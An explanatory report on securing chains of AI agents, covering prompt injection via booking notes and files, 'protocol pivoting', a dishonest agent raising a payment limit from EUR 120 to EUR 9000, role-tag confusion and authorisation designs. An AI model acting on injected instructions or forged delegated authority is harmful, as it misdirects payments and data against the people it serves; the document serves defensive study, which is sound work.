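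Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. They tested false records rather than malware commands, and their agents had different jobs, so their findings don't overturn the 2025 result. But they suggest that current models may resist an obvious order and still accept a false fact from another agent. For the expense assistant, a note reading "account updated in March" may be more dangerous than one telling it to change the account.

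A stronger model does not always guard information better. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, declined a malicious peer's request for information more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did. The researchers suspect that the two models differ in how they respond when another agent's message conflicts with their standing instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured a different outcome, the success rate of attacks that spread from a compromised agent through the coordinating agent. In its six-agent system, these attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

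The tasks and definitions of success differ too much to combine these figures into a general rate of obedience, but the figures show that caution varies with the model, its role and the form of the message. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may therefore change how cautious an agent is without changing any of its permissions.

### The "protocol pivoting" demonstrations

In October 2026, news outlets reported on demonstrations by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, against systems connected with several large organisations. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, also names Google and the US federal government.

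Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. An agent picks up a malicious instruction from some content or task and passes it to another agent as ordinary work. The second agent trusts the first because both are inside the organisation, so it carries out a command it might have refused from an outsider. In some of the demonstrations, this led to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal machines that outsiders can't reach. Infobae observes that such attacks are hard to detect because every agent may be doing what its designers intended.

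The most serious flaw, in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, scored 8 out of 10 for severity. The tool could follow a web redirect to an internal address without properly checking the destination. Google fixed it by restricting the addresses the tool may contact. A flaw at Rapid7 scored 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objected that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about how the instruction gets in, and the Google flaw is a much older kind of web vulnerability. The severity scores are therefore weak evidence of how readily agents trust one another. But calling the attack prompt injection is no reason to defend only the first agent. The second agent acted on a request because of where it came from, and it would have the same weakness if a dishonest employee or a software bug had produced the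 request. Google's repair worked by blocking the action, without making any model better at recognising malicious text.

### Checking each action outside the model

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* advises companies to assume that attackers can mislead the model and to put their controls outside it. It cites a study in which human testers got past all 12 of the prompt injection defences tested. Attackers can't argue their way past a control outside the model, because it doesn't interpret their arguments.

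Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a detailed example of such a control. Each agent has a passport, a signed document that lists the operations it may perform and limits such as a maximum payment. A separate policy sets the rules for each kind of operation. Before any tool call runs, the software around the model pauses it and sends it for a decision:

1. Deny the call if the passport is not active.
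2. Deny it if the passport does not list the operation.
3. Find the policy for the operation, and deny the call if there is none.
4. Deny it if the agent's level of verification is below the policy's minimum.
5. Compare the values in the call with the policy's rules, and deny it if it breaks any of them.
6. Refer it to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

The system signs a record of every decision. No language model takes part, so the same inputs always produce the same result. If the decision service is down, the call can't go ahead. In the expense example, the passport could allow the agent to read bookings and submit claims, with payments limited to the account on file. If a booking note leads the model to request a change of payee, the check stops the call at step 2.

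The passport check is more specific than a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500. The sandbox allows the request because the payment service is an approved address, but the passport check denies it because the amount exceeds the limit. The two controls complement each other, since the passport check offers no protection if an attacker takes over the software that is supposed to call it.

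The delay is small. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on a cloud service, excluding network round-trip time, and 174 milliseconds in a local version.

The evidence on security is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). Under the strictest policy, all 879 attempts failed and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest customer's transfer as well. The result shows that the check ran every time and that none of these attempts got past it, but not that a policy loose enough for a working bank would tell legitimate transfers from unauthorised ones. Participants also chose which policy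 to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

A bigger difficulty is that the check covers the call but not the reason for it. Suppose the company does want employees to be able to change their account through the expense assistant. The passport must then list that operation, and the check can't distinguish a call prompted by the employee from one prompted by the hotel's note. The confused deputy problem remains, although there is now a signed record of the decision. To tell the two calls apart, the check needs the employee's own authority, a label showing where the instruction came from, or a fresh confirmation from her.

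A check can also be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Lazer and colleagues tested agents that checked a file path and then opened the file, while an attacker redirected the path in between. They found that these outdated checks created weaknesses, and that explicit authorisation and restrictions on files and commands blocked particular attacks. All their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, which limits what the study can show about how easily current models are fooled but matters less for controls that don't depend on the model.

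Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several calls. Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker could split a large payment into small ones, and plans rules that keep a running total. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case with no attacker. An agent managing a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Each step passes its check, but together the steps make the network miss a mandatory recovery deadline.

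### Asking a person through a separate channel

Some actions are rare enough, and harmful enough if wrong, to justify asking a person to confirm them. The request for confirmation has to reach that person by a route that the requesting agent doesn't control. If the travel firm's message includes a telephone number for confirming the new account, calling that number doesn't verify the change. The company should contact the employee through her payroll login or a number already on file.

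A2A lets a remote agent pause a task while it waits for more information, but the answer comes back through the client agent. If an injected instruction is influencing the client, it can also influence the answer. The pause is therefore useful for collecting missing details, but it is a poor substitute for the employee's consent.

The company's code should also write the confirmation message, using the values in the pending call. An assistant that has accepted a false note may sincerely describe the change as "updating your account details", but the employee needs to see the old and new account numbers. Her approval should cover only that change.

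The model must not be able to skip this step. According to Hackaday, Meta's assistant asked for a code before changing a password, but attackers persuaded it to go ahead without one. The code added little protection because the model could waive it.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested personal assistants with traps, including occasions when the assistant should contact someone only if the user had asked it to. Three models on their own avoided violations in 45%, 68% and 65% of runs. An assistant called Fo avoided them in 93% of runs with a guardrail that holds an outgoing message until the user confirms it, and in 91% with its guardrails off, so most of the improvement came from the rest of Fo's software. Fo completed the matching legitimate tasks in 91% of cases, slightly below the 94% to 95% for the models alone.

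Simulated users had to answer Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the models alone. Simulated users don't tire of being asked, but Hylak expects real people to face so many permission requests that they switch the whole mechanism off. A company can reduce that risk by requiring confirmation only for actions such as changing a payee, and letting ordinary rules decide whether the assistant may read a booking.

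More broadly, Hylak argues that checks outside the model will not scale once different people's personal agents talk to one another. He would let his roommate's agent ask whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was, although his own agent would use the same tool to look up both answers. He concludes that security will have to move into the model, which must learn something like social tact.

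Hylak may be right that a model should judge questions about purchases such as dish soap. A developer could build a tool that answers only whether someone bought a named household item, but nobody can list every acceptable question in advance. His argument is much weaker for payments, where a rule can name the permitted accounts and a mistake can lose money. He also says that anyone could inject instructions into a system without outside enforcement, and he offers no evidence yet that models can replace that enforcement.

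### Who should provide the check

A2A requires agents to authorise requests but lets them choose how. Uchibeke has proposed the Open Agent Passport as an A2A extension to provide a method, though its first version has no model for passing narrower permissions from one agent to another.

Lotfi and colleagues want the A2A protocol itself to require more security controls. The specification makes authentication and authorisation checks mandatory, so they go too far when they say it leaves trust to implementers and expresses its security controls as optional guidance. They are more persuasive about what one agent can assume about another. Standards exist for recording a chain of delegation and for tying a credential to its rightful holder, but as long as these remain optional, a receiver can't count on a stranger's agent using them.

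Leaving everything to implementers also causes practical problems. In an industry survey that Uchibeke cites, 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned the authorisation supplied with their agent software and written their own. Teams that each write their own rules may make different mistakes, and their agents have no common way to explain a refusal to each other.

But whether a travel firm may see a card statement depends on the contract between the two companies, the employee's wishes and the law where she works, so no protocol can settle it. A compulsory rule simple enough for every A2A agent would be too loose for a bank or too strict for a restaurant guide.

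The better argument for changing the protocol is that the receiver needs evidence of who made a request. The company can write its own rule that only the employee may change her account, but it can't apply the rule to a request from outside unless it can reliably tell from the message who asked. The sender has to supply that information in a form the receiver can verify, and the two companies need a standard or a private agreement to define that form. A2A could require the evidence and still let the receiver decide what to allow.

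### When one owner controls every agent

In many systems, one company writes all the agents, sets their permissions and keeps their logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them.

Common ownership removes some reasons for suspicion. Neither agent works for a competitor, and an administrator who can already order a payment gains little by forging a message from one agent to another. If something goes wrong, the same team can inspect both agents and change their permissions. Requiring signed proof for every exchange between two small components on one machine may add complexity for little benefit.

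However, the owner controls the agents but not everything they read. All the agents in Wang and Mannby's tests of Claude Code and Codex worked for the same user, and an attacker needed only to put a file where one of them would read it. In the test with several forgeries, Claude Code's strong model detected the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it opened the files itself. The weaker sub-agent mentioned the missing line in only 96 of its 180 reports, and the strong model still accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases.

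Differences in permissions between agents matter as much as differences in ability. In one of Lazer and colleagues' experiments, a planner that can only read maintenance requests passes free text to an executor that can run commands, with no check between them. Anyone who can write a maintenance request can therefore try to make the executor run commands that the planner has no permission to run.

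Trust between an owner's agents is therefore most reasonable when the sender reads no outside material and the receiver can do nothing that the sender couldn't do itself. A second agent that only adds up the figures in the company's own claims could accept the expense assistant's instructions without much risk, because an attacker who reached it would gain no new power. A payments agent that can change bank accounts should check every request from the expense assistant, even if the same administrator installed both.

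## Carrying a person's authority through a chain of agents

An A2A login covers only one connection, so the evidence of who started a task is lost when one agent passes the task to another, unless developers add a way to carry that evidence along.

### What the third agent in a chain knows

Suppose the travel firm has no itemised bill for the employee's stay, so its agent asks the hotel's agent for one. The task has now passed from the employee through the expense assistant and the travel firm's agent to the hotel's agent, the third agent in the chain. The hotel's agent can tell from the travel firm's login that the firm is calling, but the login gives it no evidence that the employee wants her bill or that an expense assistant is involved.

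The travel firm's agent can write in its message that the employee made the request. If T is the travel firm, E the employee and p the request, the hotel has "T says (E says p)" but needs "E says p". The hotel may have a contract under which it takes the firm's word. Without one, it cannot verify from the message that the employee made the request.

Task and context identifiers aren't enough to trace a request through a chain of agents, because they can change at every step. The integration software company MuleSoft documents a chain of brokers, programs that route tasks between agents. Each receiving broker generates its own pair of identifiers, and the broker before it keeps a private mapping between the old pair and the new one. The original client never sees the later identifiers, so it could not match the hotel's records to its own without help from the agents in between.

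### How a request for credentials loses the user

The gap is most dangerous when an agent late in the chain needs more authority than it has. A2A lets an agent pause a task in a state called auth-required. The client must then obtain the authorisation. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way, and the request moves back up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

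*A2ABreak* calls the resulting weakness multi-hop identity loss. In the travel example, the hotel's agent might need access to a guest-records system:

1. The hotel's agent pauses its task and asks for authorisation.
2. The travel firm's agent pauses its own task and passes the request back.
3. The expense assistant does the same and asks the employee.
4. The employee obtains a credential from the records system and supplies it.

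At step 3 the request appears to come from the employee's own assistant. A2A has no field to show her which agent is requesting access or how many agents are between them. At step 4 the records system receives no information about who began the task or which agent will use the credential. A dishonest agent at the travel firm could keep the credential, reuse it for its own purposes, and collect more from later tasks.

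The problem remains even though version 1.0 of A2A sends credentials outside A2A messages by default. *A2ABreak* argues that nobody can enforce the protocol's protection of credentials in a chain of agents, because the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive them.

Their repair has two parts. First, every auth-required request would have to carry a signed token naming the originator and the agents in the chain, so the employee could see that the request came from the hotel's agent, two companies away. Second, the credential would work only at the records system and only for the holder of a particular private key, so the travel firm's agent couldn't reuse a copy. The researchers want this built into the protocol because it fails if any participant ignores it. They tested the idea in TLA+, a language for checking designs mathematically. The model still allowed the attack with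 A2A's existing protections, but not once the signed token was added. This supports the logic of the repair but is little evidence of how easily real companies could deploy it.

Even a perfect record of who made a request doesn't show what the employee agreed to. According to a passage in A2A's working draft that AGNTCY cites, the protocol does not define what an authorisation covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. Agents also can't assume that a credential obtained for one step authorises later messages on the same task. The implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension has to define all of this.

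### Eon's user names in the context identifier

Eon's engineers needed the user's identity because a term such as "active customer" can mean different things in different teams and regions of a company, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Without the user's identity, the remote agent would answer as a generic service account.

Rachel Neriya Schifter explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's article that the team put the user's identity in Eon's context identifiers, which contain the application, the user and the session, separated by slashes. The remote agent splits the identifier into these parts and reads the data catalogue with that user's token, so the answer includes only data that the user is allowed to see.

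Schifter explains that this works because Eon owns both the client and the server. Version 1.0 of the specification recommends that clients supply an identifier they generated only if they understand how the server will process it. Eon was still using version 0.3 when she wrote, but it meets this condition because it wrote the server. Another company's server might treat the same text as a meaningless label or reject it. A broker like MuleSoft's would issue a new identifier for the next step and would not pass on the user's name.

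The name is also unsigned, so a caller with a valid login could enter a colleague's name and nothing in A2A would reveal the substitution. Eon can accept this when its own software fills in the field, but the travel firm would have no reason to trust a name supplied by an outside agent. Schifter wants the protocol to have a proper place to state who is asking.

### Ways to carry authority

The simplest method is to forward the employee's token. The expense assistant gives it to the travel firm's agent, which gives it to the hotel's agent. MuleSoft documents a version in which a second access token is sent in the body of an A2A message, and a request without one receives an auth-required response. The last agent can verify who issued the token and for whom. But every agent along the way can use an ordinary token as freely as the employee's own assistant can, and the token doesn't record who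 handled it. Forwarding also requires a token that several services accept, which makes a stolen copy more useful.

Under OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, an agent at each step presents the token it received to an authorisation server and gets a new one for the next service. The new token can name the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor working for her, and can carry fewer permissions. After another exchange, the earlier actor appears nested inside the later one, so the hotel could see that the expense assistant and then the travel firm acted for the employee. Earlier actors are for information only, though, and access decisions depend on the subject and the current actor. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names the employee but no agent.

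Token Exchange depends on an authorisation server that the next service trusts, which is easier to arrange within one company than between several. According to AGNTCY, someone normally has to register each agent at each partner's server and exchange a secret. A draft called Client ID Metadata Documents would avoid this by letting an agent use a web address as its identity and publish its public keys there. MCP's authorisation rules of July 2026 already recommend the draft where no prior registration exists.

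Binding a token to a key prevents someone who copies only the token from using it. The token contains a fingerprint of the holder's public key, and under the DPoP standard the holder signs a new proof with the matching private key for each request. This also prevents the hotel's agent from using the travel firm's token, so each agent needs its own, and key binding therefore works best with Token Exchange. Key binding alone proves that the right program is presenting the token, but not that the employee began the task.

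With signed delegation records, each participant signs a statement naming the next agent and what that agent may do, and adds it to the statements it received. The hotel's agent can check every signature back to the employee's. An agent in the middle can't alter an earlier statement without invalidating the signature on it, but the hotel needs a trustworthy public key for every signer. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* describes one such design, HDP, which links a human's authorisation to a sequence of delegations that agents can add to but not otherwise change. HDP relies on the application to check that no agent passes on more permissions than it received.

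Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, build that restriction into the token. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. The issuer has a secret key K and computes the first code:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add a restriction, a holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, new restriction)

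The holder passes on the new code and drops the old one. The next agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove any, because that would require the earlier code, which can't be computed from the new one. The issuer knows K, so it can recompute the whole series of codes and then enforce every restriction. If the hotel issued a macaroon for the employee's bills, her assistant could add "March stay only", and the travel firm's agent could add "expires tonight".

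| Method | What the last agent can verify | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding a token | The issuer granted access for this user | A token that several services accept | Any agent that handles an ordinary token can reuse it |
| OAuth Token Exchange | The user, the current agent and, if included, earlier agents | An authorisation server the last agent trusts | Narrowing depends on the server's policy |
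| Key-bound token | The caller holds the right private key | A separate token and key for each agent | Proves nothing about who began the task |
| Signed delegation records | Who delegated what to whom | Public keys for all signers | Scopes can grow unless someone compares them |
| Macaroon | Nobody has removed a restriction | A verifier with the issuer's secret key, or access to one | Doesn't by itself identify who added a restriction |

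A system can combine these. AGNTCY has published an illustrative token that names a person, two nested agents, a key, an A2A task and a single permitted action, restarting one payments service. Such a token would prove much more than a general login. AGNTCY's own identity service doesn't issue them yet. It enforces rules about which tools an agent may use, and those rules don't change from one task to the next.

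### Drafts at the IETF

Several groups are trying to standardise parts of this through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document, and its presence on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. The IETF's AAuth draft (August 2026) carries the usual notice that a draft is valid for at most six months and that another document may replace it at any time.

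The draft closest to A2A, *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Yuan, 2025), proposed embedding the chain of calls in a signed token that accompanies a transaction. Liu and Yuan last revised it in October 2025, and the IETF now lists it as expired. The more general Transaction Tokens draft continues separately, but AGNTCY describes it as a way to carry the history of a request within a single trust domain, and the expense assistant, the travel firm and the hotel belong to three different domains.

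A newer draft from July, published through the IETF (2026), covers authentication and authorisation for AI agents in general. The IETF's A2A Trust draft (2026), from September, addresses agents that create other agents. It states that no current standard lets a resource verify that a newly created agent is legitimate and hasn't gained extra permissions, and it proposes reusing the certificate methods that already secure websites.

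The Agent Identity Protocol (March 2026) and the Agent Passport System (July 2026) both include delegation over several steps and rules for narrowing permissions, according to the comparison in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. The Agent Identity Protocol specifies how to work with A2A, while the Agent Passport System has only an experimental A2A adapter. The Agent Identity Protocol draft would have lapsed in September unless its author renewed it.

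DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* presents an A2A extension for authorisation during a task. The extension uses verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a holder can show to other parties. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is experimental, and its maintainers warn of breaking changes. A company connecting agents today can therefore build on older, stable OAuth standards, but it has no finished standard for combining them along an A2A chain.

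### The NTNU reimbursement experiment

In 2026, three researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) reported testing one such combination. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* describes a health insurance claim with invented data and four participants. A reimbursement client starts the request. The patient's agent specifies the action, treatment, coverage, beneficiary and maximum amount it authorises. The hospital's agent validates the claim and forwards it to the insurer's agent, which decides the claim.

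The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before. The table gives median times for local security processing.

| Configuration | What it adds | Time | Message data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the basic A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the authority that came from earlier in the chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
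| C3 | A signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

C1 uses Secure Passport, a sample extension in the A2A project's code repository. The extension adds fields to a message for the caller's identifier, an optional session identifier, structured information about the caller's state and an optional signature, which the researchers made compulsory. Secure Passport describes only the agent making the current call, so the insurer's agent receives the hospital agent's passport but still needs separate evidence of what the patient's agent authorised.

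C2 supplies that evidence in a record containing:

- the identity of the originator and a hash of its context;
- a hash of the authorisation details;
- the path of delegation;
- the start and end of the period of validity;
- a number that the verifier accepts only once.

The record contains a hash of the authorisation, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the authorisation changes. The insurer's agent recomputes the hash from the authorisation it receives and compares it with the one in the record. The record is also protected by an HMAC, a code computed from the record with a key shared by the components that create or check the evidence. If anyone without the key changes the record, the HMAC no longer matches.

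In C3, each agent signs its own request with a private key. The signature covers the sender, the receiver, the time, the text, the security data and a single-use number separate from the authorisation's own. Forwarding a claim creates a new request with a new number, so the hospital's agent could sign a genuine request that reuses an authorisation the insurer has already accepted. The check on the authorisation's number catches this.

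The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. It caught an impersonated sender, altered text, altered details such as the beneficiary or amount, an unexpected agent in the path, replayed messages and expired evidence. The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the prototype rejected all 500 attempts. They caution that these repetitions don't estimate how often it would catch other attacks, since the same code treats the same input the same way. The score of 14 out of 15 likewise records which checks worked and doesn't mean the prototype has a 93% chance of stopping an attacker.

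In the attack that passed, the researchers added permission to approve a reimbursement to the permissions that the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital's agent. The path check verified that the expected agents appeared in the expected order and that the path ended at the insurer. It never compared one agent's permissions with the next agent's, so it accepted the wider permission. The researchers tested the path check in isolation, and an outsider without the HMAC key could not have used this attack against the complete system.

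### How EUR 120 became EUR 9000

An experiment separate from the fifteen attacks tested a dishonest hospital agent. The patient's agent had authorised at most EUR 120, but the hospital's agent changed the limit to EUR 9000 and computed a new fingerprint for the altered details. It then added its own legitimate entry to the delegation path, which also produced a new HMAC code for the record, and signed the request with its own private key. The insurer's agent checked the request, the caller, the evidence and the path, and accepted them all.

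The cryptography worked correctly, but the hospital's agent held the shared key, so it could produce evidence as valid as anything from the patient's agent. A correct HMAC proves that some holder of the key made the record, but not which one. The flaw matters in practice because the evidence should constrain participants like the hospital, which belongs to the chain, has a genuine login and may gain from a larger payment.

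One remedy is for the patient's agent to sign the authorisation with a private key that nobody else has. The hospital's agent could read and verify the limit, but couldn't sign a new one in the patient agent's name. The prototype already gave its participants individual keys for signing requests, so the change looks modest for this small, fixed group. It would be harder among participants that had never dealt with each other, because the insurer would have to find out whose public key it was using.

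A macaroon issued by the insurer would also have kept the limit at EUR 120. It too relies on HMAC, but the insurer would have kept the original key, K, and the hospital's agent would have received only the latest code in the series. The agent could have added "at most EUR 9000", but the insurer would have enforced both restrictions, so the lower limit would still have applied.

The complete prototype adds a median of 5.11 milliseconds of processing, and about 13 milliseconds or more in the slowest 5% of runs. Its 3.87 kB of data is more than seven times the size of the basic message, and the evidence of inherited authority makes up the largest share. Neither the delay nor the data size seems likely to matter for a business claim that waits on a language model, but both measurements come from 100 runs per configuration on one Windows computer. The timings exclude the network, encrypted connections,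 the discovery of other agents and permanent storage.

The security results have similar limits. All four participants knew the path in advance, and the study left out how keys are distributed, replaced and cancelled. The prototype kept its lists of used numbers in memory, so it lost them on restart. The study also didn't test two copies of a request arriving at once, or an insurer that runs several servers. A real insurer would need a shared, permanent list; otherwise an attacker might replay a claim to a server that had not seen it.

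### What narrowing permissions can guarantee

The missing check in the NTNU prototype has a short mathematical form. If Scopeᵢ is the set of actions that an agent may perform at step i, then every handover must satisfy

Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The condition expresses attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. If it holds at every step, the last agent can do only what the originator permitted. Enforcing it would have stopped the added approval permission, which was missing from the earlier scope. It would also have stopped the larger payment, provided the insurer had a genuine copy of the original limit to check against.

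The comparison is easy for amounts of money and harder for ordinary work, where two companies may use different names for the same permission or the same name for different ones. An A2A message also has no field for the skill or operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. Because a caller could declare anything, the declaration may narrow the caller's existing permissions but not extend them, and the receiver must still check the work it performs.

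Attenuation also can't ensure that an agent does only what the person asked, because it limits only what the agent may do. Suppose the employee lets her assistant collect bills from a March trip and file claims of up to €500. An instruction hidden in one of the bills leads the assistant to claim €480 for a spa package she never bought. She didn't ask for this claim, but the assistant has permission to file it, the amount is below the limit, and every signature in the chain is valid.

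AGNTCY would show the person approving such a step the objective she originally set and the action an agent now proposes, which would help her spot the spa package. Software further down the chain can't compare the two reliably, because the objective is free-form prose. The IETF draft *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)* (February 2026) aims to tie delegation to a purpose and let agents verify the stated intent cryptographically. A signature can show that nobody changed the words "claim my hotel costs", but a person or program must still decide whether a spa package counts as a hotel cost. To recognise that the €480 claim was never the employee's idea, the assistant would need to know that it came from the invoice.

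## Keeping an instruction's origin attached inside the model

The assistant's software fetched the invoice behind the spa claim, so it could have recorded where that text came from. Unless a developer has arranged otherwise, the software then joins the invoice to the employee's request and gives the model both as one text, with nothing to mark where each part came from.

### From the HTTP request to the prompt

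When the expense assistant writes to the travel firm's agent, the firm's server checks the credential in the HTTP header and passes only the body text to the model. The server is right to withhold the credential, because an attacker might persuade the model to repeat it. But if the server also withholds the result of the check, the model has no reliable evidence of who sent the text.

One example is Google's *feat: Allow custom part converters in A2A classes*, a 2025 code change to its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents. In that code, one function converted each part of an incoming A2A message and combined them into a single model input with the role "user". It also used the A2A context identifier as the session identifier, so the text joined the rest of that conversation. The change let developers supply their own conversion function, which is a natural place to add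 a note of the text's origin. However, their function received one message part at a time and had no input for the caller's verified identity, so developers had to supply it another way. Later versions may differ, but Google's *Class PartConverter*, a reference page for ADK's Java edition, still lists a method that turns a remote call into a user part.

The word "user" changes meaning during this conversion. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and in *Role*, a Google Cloud reference page for its data agents, it indicates only the direction of a message, but in a chat model's input it marks the person whose requests the model is supposed to carry out. The expense assistant's request can therefore reach the travel firm's model with the same standing as a human customer's request, even though neither side has broken the protocol.

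Replies keep slightly more information about their origin. The specification recommends that agents return results as artifacts and use messages for communication, so the expense assistant's code can tell that the booking record is the output of a task. ADK also recorded the remote agent's name as the author of each reply, so the booking record is attributed to the travel firm's agent even though the hotel wrote the notes.

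### What a signature on a message covers

A2A messages have no signature field, but adding one would not solve this problem. Suppose the travel firm's agent sends a request followed by the hotel's notes, and signs the whole message. A valid signature proves that the firm sent exactly this text, but it doesn't show which words are the firm's request and which are the hotel's notes. If the notes contain an instruction, the signature covers it just as it covers the firm's request.

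The sender could put r and q in separate parts, since A2A lets each part have its own metadata, and an extension could define a field for the author. A signature over that structure would show that the travel firm attributes q to the hotel. This works only if the firm's software keeps the notes separate from the request. Once the firm's model has rewritten both as one paragraph, the software can no longer mark which text came from the hotel. Even if the sender marks the boundary correctly, the receiver's software can lose it when building the prompt.

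### Marking untrusted text

The easiest remedy is to mark the boundary in the prompt. Software can put the booking notes between delimiters, or give them the role "tool", and add a standing instruction to treat marked text as data. Some schemes repeat the mark throughout the passage so that one is always nearby. This takes a little string handling and gives the model some extra text to process.

The weakness is that the model has to interpret the mark along with everything else. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models represent the role tags that already divide a chat model's input into system, user and tool text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could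 learn only their effect. The researchers then took text that people had written in 200 real conversations, changed its tags from "user" to "tool", and applied the classifier to it.

If the models relied on the tags, the classifier should have identified this text as tool output. Instead, across four open models, it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models seem to infer the source of a text largely from its style.

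This internal reading also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the hidden command's success rate rose from 2% in the group where it registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most.

The experiment tested ordinary role tags, so it doesn't show that every marking scheme fails. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers left larger ones to future work. Models can resist an injection without recognising where it came from. In a separate test of OpenAI models from 2025, ordinary hidden commands succeeded in 26% of attempts against the small open model gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% against the others. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns, which may not cover a new attack.

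Marking an instruction's origin is harder with peer agents because they write much like people. A request from the expense assistant looks like a customer's request, so the model has to give the tag more weight than the style of the whole message. The ADK code described above also tagged other agents' messages as "user".

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Model developers can also train a model to give some sources precedence over others. Wallace and colleagues proposed this instruction hierarchy in 2024. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the ranking as

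system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

where ≻ means "outranks". When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. For example, if the operator's system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, an email that the agent retrieves can't override the ban.

A developer can't apply this ranking just by sorting messages into instructions and data beforehand, because the model has to recognise a directive before it can rank it. The same paper shows that an identical email can be plain information in one conversation and imply a directive in another, depending on what the user has asked the agent to do.

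A peer agent has no obvious place in the ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by how far the system's designer trusts its source, but observes that training fixes the role labels a model recognises. The travel firm's developers must therefore fit the expense assistant into an existing role. If they choose "user", invoice lines that the assistant quotes rank as high as a customer's words. If they choose "tool", the model may ignore legitimate requests. No single rank can express that the assistant is allowed to ask for its own company's bookings but not to cancel them.

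Models also don't follow the ranking reliably. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they often break it. It explains that most benchmarks can't identify the cause because when a text's source changes, its position in the input, its chat role and the label that names it usually change too. The study therefore separates these three factors in tests of 14 open-weight models, using instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. It also argues that tests of two conflicting instructions can't predict what a model will do with three or more. A travel claim can easily involve instructions from the company, the employee, the travel firm and the hotel.

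Ye and colleagues also found that the later text came in the input, the less the model registered it as system text, and that inserting system tags had no effect. An operator therefore can't assume that a reminder placed late in a long conversation will have as much authority as the opening instructions.

A company that rents a model has little control over this training. The model's developer has to do it, with data such as *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training the instruction hierarchy. Every application that uses the model then benefits without any change to its code. The risk is that the model learns to treat a type of request as suspicious whoever makes it. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to treat file uploads as suspicious must also treat a user's legitimate upload that way, which moves the decision from the person in charge to the model.

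### Tracking labels outside the model

Information-flow control uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to track where text came from. The code attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before an action. The labels usually cover confidentiality (who may receive the data) and integrity (how far to trust it). Low-integrity data should not influence an action that requires higher-integrity inputs, a rule that *SPA* (2026) traces to earlier work by Biba.

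Two systems from 2025 apply this to agents: CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by Costa and colleagues. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, both build on a design called Dual LLM, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and can call tools, but doesn't see untrusted text. Another, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but can't call tools. The expense claim could work like this:

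1. The planner reads only the employee's request and decides to fetch the booking record, extract the total and file a claim.
2. Code fetches the record from the travel firm's agent and stores it in a variable labelled untrusted. The planner can refer to the variable but can't read its contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the record and returns the total, which code also labels untrusted.
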